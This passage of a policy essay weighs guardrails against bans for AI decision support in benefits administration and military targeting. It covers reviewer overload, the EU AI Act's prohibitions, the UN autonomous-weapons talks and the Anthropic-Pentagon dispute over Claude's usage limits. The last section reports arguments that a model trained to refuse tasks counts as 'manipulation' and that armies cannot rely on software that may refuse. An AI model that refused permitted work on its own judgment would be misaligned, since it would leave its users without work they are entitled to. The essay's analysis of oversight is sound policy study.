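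The GDPR row is doubtful because approval rates, like the Polish override rate, don't settle the question. If reviewers object only to errors they catch, hurried reviewers accept 99.2% of the recommendations and careful ones 98.2%. Both groups look like the banks that nearly always followed SCHUFA's score, so a court would have to find out what the reviewers examined before they agreed.

The AI Act's requirement that two people check a match can let more errors through if no rule sets how long each check must take. If the recommendations were face matches and the same ten reviewers had to check each one twice, they would have 36 seconds per check. An error would pass only if both reviewers confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer catches 20% of errors in that time, and they miss errors independently. Both will then miss 64%, or about 38 of the 60 errors, slightly more than the 36 that pass when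 one person has 72 seconds. The second check helps only if each reviewer still catches more than about 23% of errors in half the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that threshold rises to about 30%.

### Why the wording is flexible, and what critics answer

Governments have good reason not to set a fixed minimum review time. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States argued that the right level of human judgement depends on the context and can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The AI Act likewise requires oversight to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Someone deciding whether to strike a building needs more than five seconds, but a ten-minute minimum would be far too long for intercepting an incoming rocket. A legislator setting one minimum would also have to guess how quickly people can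 review the output of software that doesn't exist yet.

Critics reply that the supervised institution decides what "appropriate" means and often has its own reasons to hurry. Green made a similar complaint about "meaningful" oversight in civilian policies. But a rule that doesn't specify a number can still require somebody to set one.

American medical law already limits the workload in another job where people look for rare problems under pressure. Under rules based on a 1988 statute, a technician who examines slides for signs of cervical cancer may look at no more than 100 in 24 hours, over at least eight hours of work. That allows nearly five minutes for each slide. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each technician based on performance and reassess it every six months, and laboratories may not use the 100-slide maximum as a target. Laboratories must also re-examine at least a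 tenth of the cases that technicians judged normal. If a device picks out the parts of a slide to examine and the technician looks only at those, the slide counts as half.

The figure of 100 does not transfer to benefit claims or targets, which vary more than slides do, but the method could. Each institution would test how many cases its reviewers can handle before they start missing planted errors, publish that limit where secrecy allows, and slow or stop the software when the caseload exceeds it. If the imaginary agency's limit were 36 cases a day per reviewer, its ten reviewers could approve 360 recommendations a day rather than 3,000. The agency would then have to hire more people, slow the software, or admit that it decides most cases automatically, which would oblige a European agency to show a legal basis and safeguards.

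## Would outright restrictions protect people better than guardrails?

A caseload limit like the one for cervical slides is a guardrail. An outright restriction would prevent harm from the software's errors that reviewers miss, but it would also prevent anyone from benefiting from the software.

Few people argue for only restrictions or only guardrails. The Red Cross wants states to forbid some autonomous weapons and limit the rest, and even writers who want more AI in targeting would bar it from making certain judgements. They disagree mainly about which uses to forbid and whether people will keep to a ban once a war or a backlog makes it inconvenient.

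### The case for guardrails

An essay on targeting in War on the Rocks argues that Western armies cannot keep their present form of oversight and also use AI at full speed, so they should redesign the oversight. It says that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, the reported pace at the start of the war with Iran, leave about 86 seconds per decision. That figure assumes that one person worked around the clock and approved each target just before the strike. Twenty people splitting the work would have had 29 minutes for each target, and planners had several days. But the essay is right that an army can't use a procedure designed for a few targets a day to approve a thousand.

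Its main proposal is to use AI to check targets as well as find them. A second system would challenge every recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds, look up precedents and warn of trouble with allies. It could make the same errors as the first, especially if both use the same file. But a ban on all AI in targeting would rule out this second system, along with software that compares old and new satellite images and might have revealed the school in Minab.

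The essay also calls for allied governments to agree now on which judgements must stay human. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser advises on whether the army could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser advises on whether it should. In the essay's example, a commander responsible for many deaths is in a compound near a site of great cultural significance and is secretly negotiating a ceasefire. The strike would be lawful, but it would almost certainly end the talks, and he is about to leave for an unknown place. No formula can weigh these considerations against each other, so a person has to decide and answer for the result. The essay accepts that the line between human and machine judgements could move as AI improves, and a guardrail is easier to change than a treaty.

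Bans are also hard to word. According to the essay, a state can ban a physical weapon more easily than a judgement made as part of a process. Suppose a parliament forbids "AI in targeting". If the ban covers software that translates intercepted calls or sharpens photographs, the army loses tools that hardly anyone objects to. If it doesn't, a supplier can get around the ban by describing a target-ranking program as one that sorts files. A guardrail can avoid this problem by regulating the strike, for example by requiring a recent image of every targeted building, whatever software was used to select it.

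Outsiders need a way to check whether guardrails work. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan calls for armies to give commanders the time and authority to question AI, and to document decisions in a form that independent reviewers can use. She describes the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024. The Independent and Airwars identified him this year as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. If it takes journalists about two years to connect a single death to an AI system, the public can't tell how well guardrails have worked in thousands of other strikes.

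### The case for restrictions

Most guardrails depend on a person acting correctly at the right moment. A ban on using software to suspend benefits removes that dependence, because a tired caseworker would have no recommendation to misjudge. The agency would still make mistakes, since people also misread files, but it could not make 3,000 decisions a day with ten staff.

A ban also leaves less room for exceptions. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed the alerts about old data before the Minab strike because they were in a hurry. People who see an alert can decide whether to act on it, and someone with a deadline can usually find a reason not to.

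Bans can give way too. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the treaty against anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia. Amoroso and colleagues count such withdrawals among the obstacles to any new arms treaty. But abandoning a ban takes longer, and more people notice. Those governments had to explain themselves in public, win votes in parliament and wait six months, whereas a commander can bypass an alert in seconds without anyone outside the headquarters finding out.

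Restrictions can also shift the burden of proof. Under a guardrail, a critic has to show that a system does harm, often without access to its records. The Polish ministry, for example, kept its scoring rules secret until a court intervened. Under a ban with exceptions, like the one the Institute for Law & AI proposes for high-risk government uses, an agency has to show in advance that its system is safe enough.

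Breaches of a ban are easier to prove than breaches of a rule that requires careful human review. If an agency used a forbidden tool in 2% of its cases and this left a trace in the files, an inspector who read 150 random files would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That file would be enough to prove the breach, whereas a single quick approval doesn't prove that a reviewer was careless.

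### What the European Union forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2025, long before the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin. It forbids, among other things:

- harmful manipulation, and exploiting people's age, disability or poverty
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
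- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet or camera footage
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions

The exceptions still allow decisions under time pressure. Police may use live face recognition to search for abducted people, prevent an imminent attack or find suspects in certain serious crimes, if national law permits it. They normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first, but in an emergency they can start at once and apply within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must end the search and delete the results, but they can't undo any stops they have already made.

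The Act's ban on predicting crime contains the word "solely", which Green criticised in other rules, but this ban is harder to evade than those rules. The Act exempts software that supports a human assessment only if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, so an officer's agreement with a risk score is not enough.

None of these bans would clearly have stopped the scandals in public administration. The Dutch risk model might count as social scoring, but banning it would have left the strict repayment rule in place. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover simple formulas like Robodebt's. A ban on wrongly calculated debts would have protected more Australians than a ban on AI. The Act also exempts purely military uses, so it could not have affected the strikes.

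### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Red Cross and the Stop Killer Robots campaign want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The Red Cross's proposal combines bans with guardrails. States would prohibit weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict and weapons that target human beings, and would restrict all others. A system that shoots down rockets could therefore remain in service, with limits on where and for how long it operates.

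States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. Its members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before these had become standard in any army. But they decide by consensus, so one state can block a new rule. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. According to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article citing Reuters, around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach.

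The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections. Instead, government experts have two years to draw up an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

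Those states could write a treaty elsewhere without anyone else's consent, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But if the countries that build the most advanced weapons didn't join, the treaty would mainly bind states with less to give up.

Even a treaty that every state joined would leave a gap if it covered only weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. It would not have covered the Minab strike, where people approved the target using decision support. Amoroso and colleagues therefore want international rules for decision support as well, requiring that commanders be able to check whether a system's conclusions are true, judge its advice and foresee the effects of following it. If states can't agree on a treaty, Amoroso and colleagues would put these duties into national doctrine and military manuals, which would be quicker but would leave each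 army to supervise itself.

### Keeping AI away from the nuclear button

In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and does not provide for inspections. Keating connects it with the hope that someone like Petrov will be on duty.

The statement forbids very little, because it does not cover early-warning software. As Amoroso and colleagues note, nuclear states have not ruled out AI that detects launches, spots preparations for an attack or helps to choose a response. A leader who receives a false alarm from such software could order a launch without violating the statement. Amoroso and colleagues add that lawyers have not settled whether a state may plead an honest mistake if it responds to an attack that never happened.

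A simple game offers one possible explanation for why the two countries could agree on this but not on other weapons. In the game, two rivals each decide whether to let software act without human approval. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0.

Suppose two rival states agree not to let military software act without human approval. If a state would gain more by breaking the agreement alone than if both kept it, and would be worst off keeping it alone, it does better to break it whatever its rival does. Both then end up worse off than if they had kept it. Autonomous drones may fit this case, because the faster side could win battles with them. If a state would gain less by breaking the agreement alone than if both kept it, it does better to keep it when it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. Automating a nuclear launch probably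 fits this second case, because it could start a war by accident and gains little for a country whose submarines would survive a first strike. Verification is therefore enough to protect some agreements, while others also need a penalty for cheating.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also impose restrictions by contract. Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, tried this with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not oppose military AI. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that democracies need AI to defend themselves, and that Anthropic had been the first company of its kind to put models on the government's classified networks.

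According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which quotes documents from both sides, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Shany and Shereshevsky make a similar argument about lawful strikes. In both cases, the law used to rely on limits to how much people could do.

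The government mainly argued that it, not its suppliers, should decide how the military uses AI. A January 2026 memorandum by Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would hold no veto over his department. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, later wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The argument has force because voters can't remove a chief executive, and an army can't safely plan an operation around software that may refuse a task.

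Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its products in their work for the Pentagon. Because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

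In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also noted that the Pentagon had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude because it was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

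On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, whereas the law at issue in California requires an adversary. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

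Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings before (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

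The dispute shows the limits of a private ban, whoever wins. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, and Judge Lin found that it had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. A customer who dislikes such a ban can also go to a competitor. And the ban did not cover recommending targets for people to approve. According to War on the Rocks, Maven ran on Claude when it helped generate and rank targets in the war with Iran. Congress could write both of Anthropic's limits into law, which would bind every supplier and answer the objection that a company is making military policy.

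### Four kinds of failure

Whether a ban or a guardrail protects people better depends on what goes wrong. The table applies both to four kinds of failure.

| Failure | Would a guardrail prevent it? | Would a ban? | How to check compliance | What would be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale data, as at Minab | Yes, if nobody can waive a recent check of each building | Probably not | Dates and images in the target files | Guardrail: some surprise. Ban: tools that find old entries |
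| Overload, as reported with Lavender | Yes, if outsiders control a cap on cases | Yes, if it covers AI-generated lists of people | Logs for a cap, inspections for a ban | Cap: volume. Ban: correct identifications as well |
| Escalation between rival systems | Only if both sides adopt it | Only if both sides obey it | Very difficult | Speed against a rival that cheats |
| Unlawful purpose | No | Yes, if someone independent enforces it | Courts, outside audits, whistleblowers | Little, if the ban is narrow |

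Even a ban on AI-generated target lists might not have saved the school in Minab, since the compound reportedly came from an older list that people had compiled. Without Maven, planners might have had to choose fewer targets for the first day, but we can't know whether they would have dropped the compound.

When reviewers are overloaded, a cap on approvals and a ban can have similar effects. If an army lets each reviewer approve only as many names as she can investigate, most of an AI-generated list becomes useless. A cap still lets the army use the best of the list, but a commander under pressure can soon raise the limit. A ban is safer where outsiders can't inspect the logs, although secrecy makes a ban hard to enforce too.

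Escalation is different because no single institution controls both sides. A stock exchange can halt every trader at once, but if one country pauses its systems for five minutes during a crisis, its rival's may keep going. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they would struggle to verify that a drone needs a human's approval, since its owner could remove that requirement with a software update after they leave. The two sides could still exchange warnings about exercises or rehearse a joint halt, which would help against accidents even if neither trusts the other's software.

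Guardrails are worst at stopping an unlawful purpose. If a government wants to track its critics, guardrails such as a clearer screen and a well-rested analyst help it do so more accurately. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the overseer lacks fitting intentions. A ban gives courts and whistleblowers a definite rule to cite, but the government that breaks it may also control the enforcers. The AI Act has a milder form of this weakness. A company that engages in a forbidden practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides whether and to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

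### Presuming a strike unlawful

Some proposals combine a limit with a ban. Shereshevsky describes one that he and Shany have explored. The law would presume a strike illegal if the army used AI decision support for it and the expected harm to civilians exceeded a fixed threshold. Alternatively, the law would permit such strikes only against high-value targets. Under the presumption, a commander who wanted to exceed the threshold would have to justify doing so, instead of relying on the discretion that the proportionality rule now allows.

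Shereshevsky acknowledges that a high-value target is difficult to define. He also warns that an enemy that knows the threshold might move its fighters among civilians. A strict number would then protect the fighters while putting more civilians in danger.

Whether a strike crossed the threshold would also depend on the estimate of civilian harm, and that estimate depends on the data. Planners who believed the school in Minab was a military building would have expected few or no civilian deaths, so the presumption would not have applied. The presumption limits only the harm that an army foresees.

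A limit on each strike also wouldn't restrain the total number of civilian deaths. With a threshold of ten expected deaths, an army could carry out 1,000 strikes expected to kill five civilians each, or 5,000 in total, without triggering the presumption. The total was Shany and Shereshevsky's original concern. A second ceiling, on the expected deaths in a whole campaign, would address it more directly, but states would find that much harder to accept because they might reach the ceiling while the enemy was still fighting.

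American practice illustrates the risk of letting military leaders judge exceptions to a restriction. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that July that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and he had approved them all. The rule may have discouraged commanders from proposing others, which the approval figures would not show. But a presumption that the army's own leadership can lift would probably work in much the same way. An investigator from outside the chain of command could review the justifications afterwards, when there is no hurry.

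A threshold can also turn into an allowance. Some of the sources who described Lavender said the Israeli military permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. The military denies having such a policy and says it assesses each strike individually. If the law set a threshold of ten civilian deaths, planners might come to regard nine as acceptable, so the law would have to state that the ordinary proportionality rule still applies below the threshold.

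### Does restraint mean defeat?

Opponents of restrictions often argue that an adversary without them will act faster and win. This is plausible when the enemy determines how quickly a defender must respond. A ship that must wait for human approval of every shot may not survive a swarm of missiles, which is why the Red Cross's proposal would leave room for defensive systems.

That argument is much less plausible for planned strikes on buildings. At ten minutes per target, 20 analysts could have checked the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran in a little over eight hours, which would have delayed the United States by about one working day. If even that was too long, commanders could have struck the urgent targets first.

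War on the Rocks goes further and claims that restraint is a strategic advantage because it holds alliances together and keeps voters behind a war. The essay gives no evidence of how large this advantage is, and allies have stayed together through wars that many of their citizens considered unjust. NATO members also disagree on the rules, with Belgium helping lead the call for a treaty that the United States opposed. It is easier to defend the smaller claim that a lawful strike can do an army more harm than good if it ends ceasefire talks or turns a local population hostile.

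### Do guardrails only legitimise?

Some critics fear that guardrails make dangerous systems respectable without making them safe. Green's examples show that this happens, but guardrails can also protect people. Call workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores, and a cap on volume would have protected Robodebt's recipients even if nobody had read the letters.

Bans can also legitimise the uses they don't cover. A ban on autonomous weapons may reassure the public that humans make the decisions, while analysts approve AI-generated targets in seconds. The 2024 nuclear statement may similarly reassure people about early-warning software, which it doesn't cover. Anthropic's two red lines attracted far more attention than the use of Claude in Maven, which the red lines allowed.

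An institution can show whether its rules do more than reassure people by publishing how many actions the rules have delayed, changed or stopped, and by letting an outsider check a sample. If a headquarters approved 5,000 strikes in a year and its rules never delayed any of them, either its targeting was almost flawless or the rules protected nobody.
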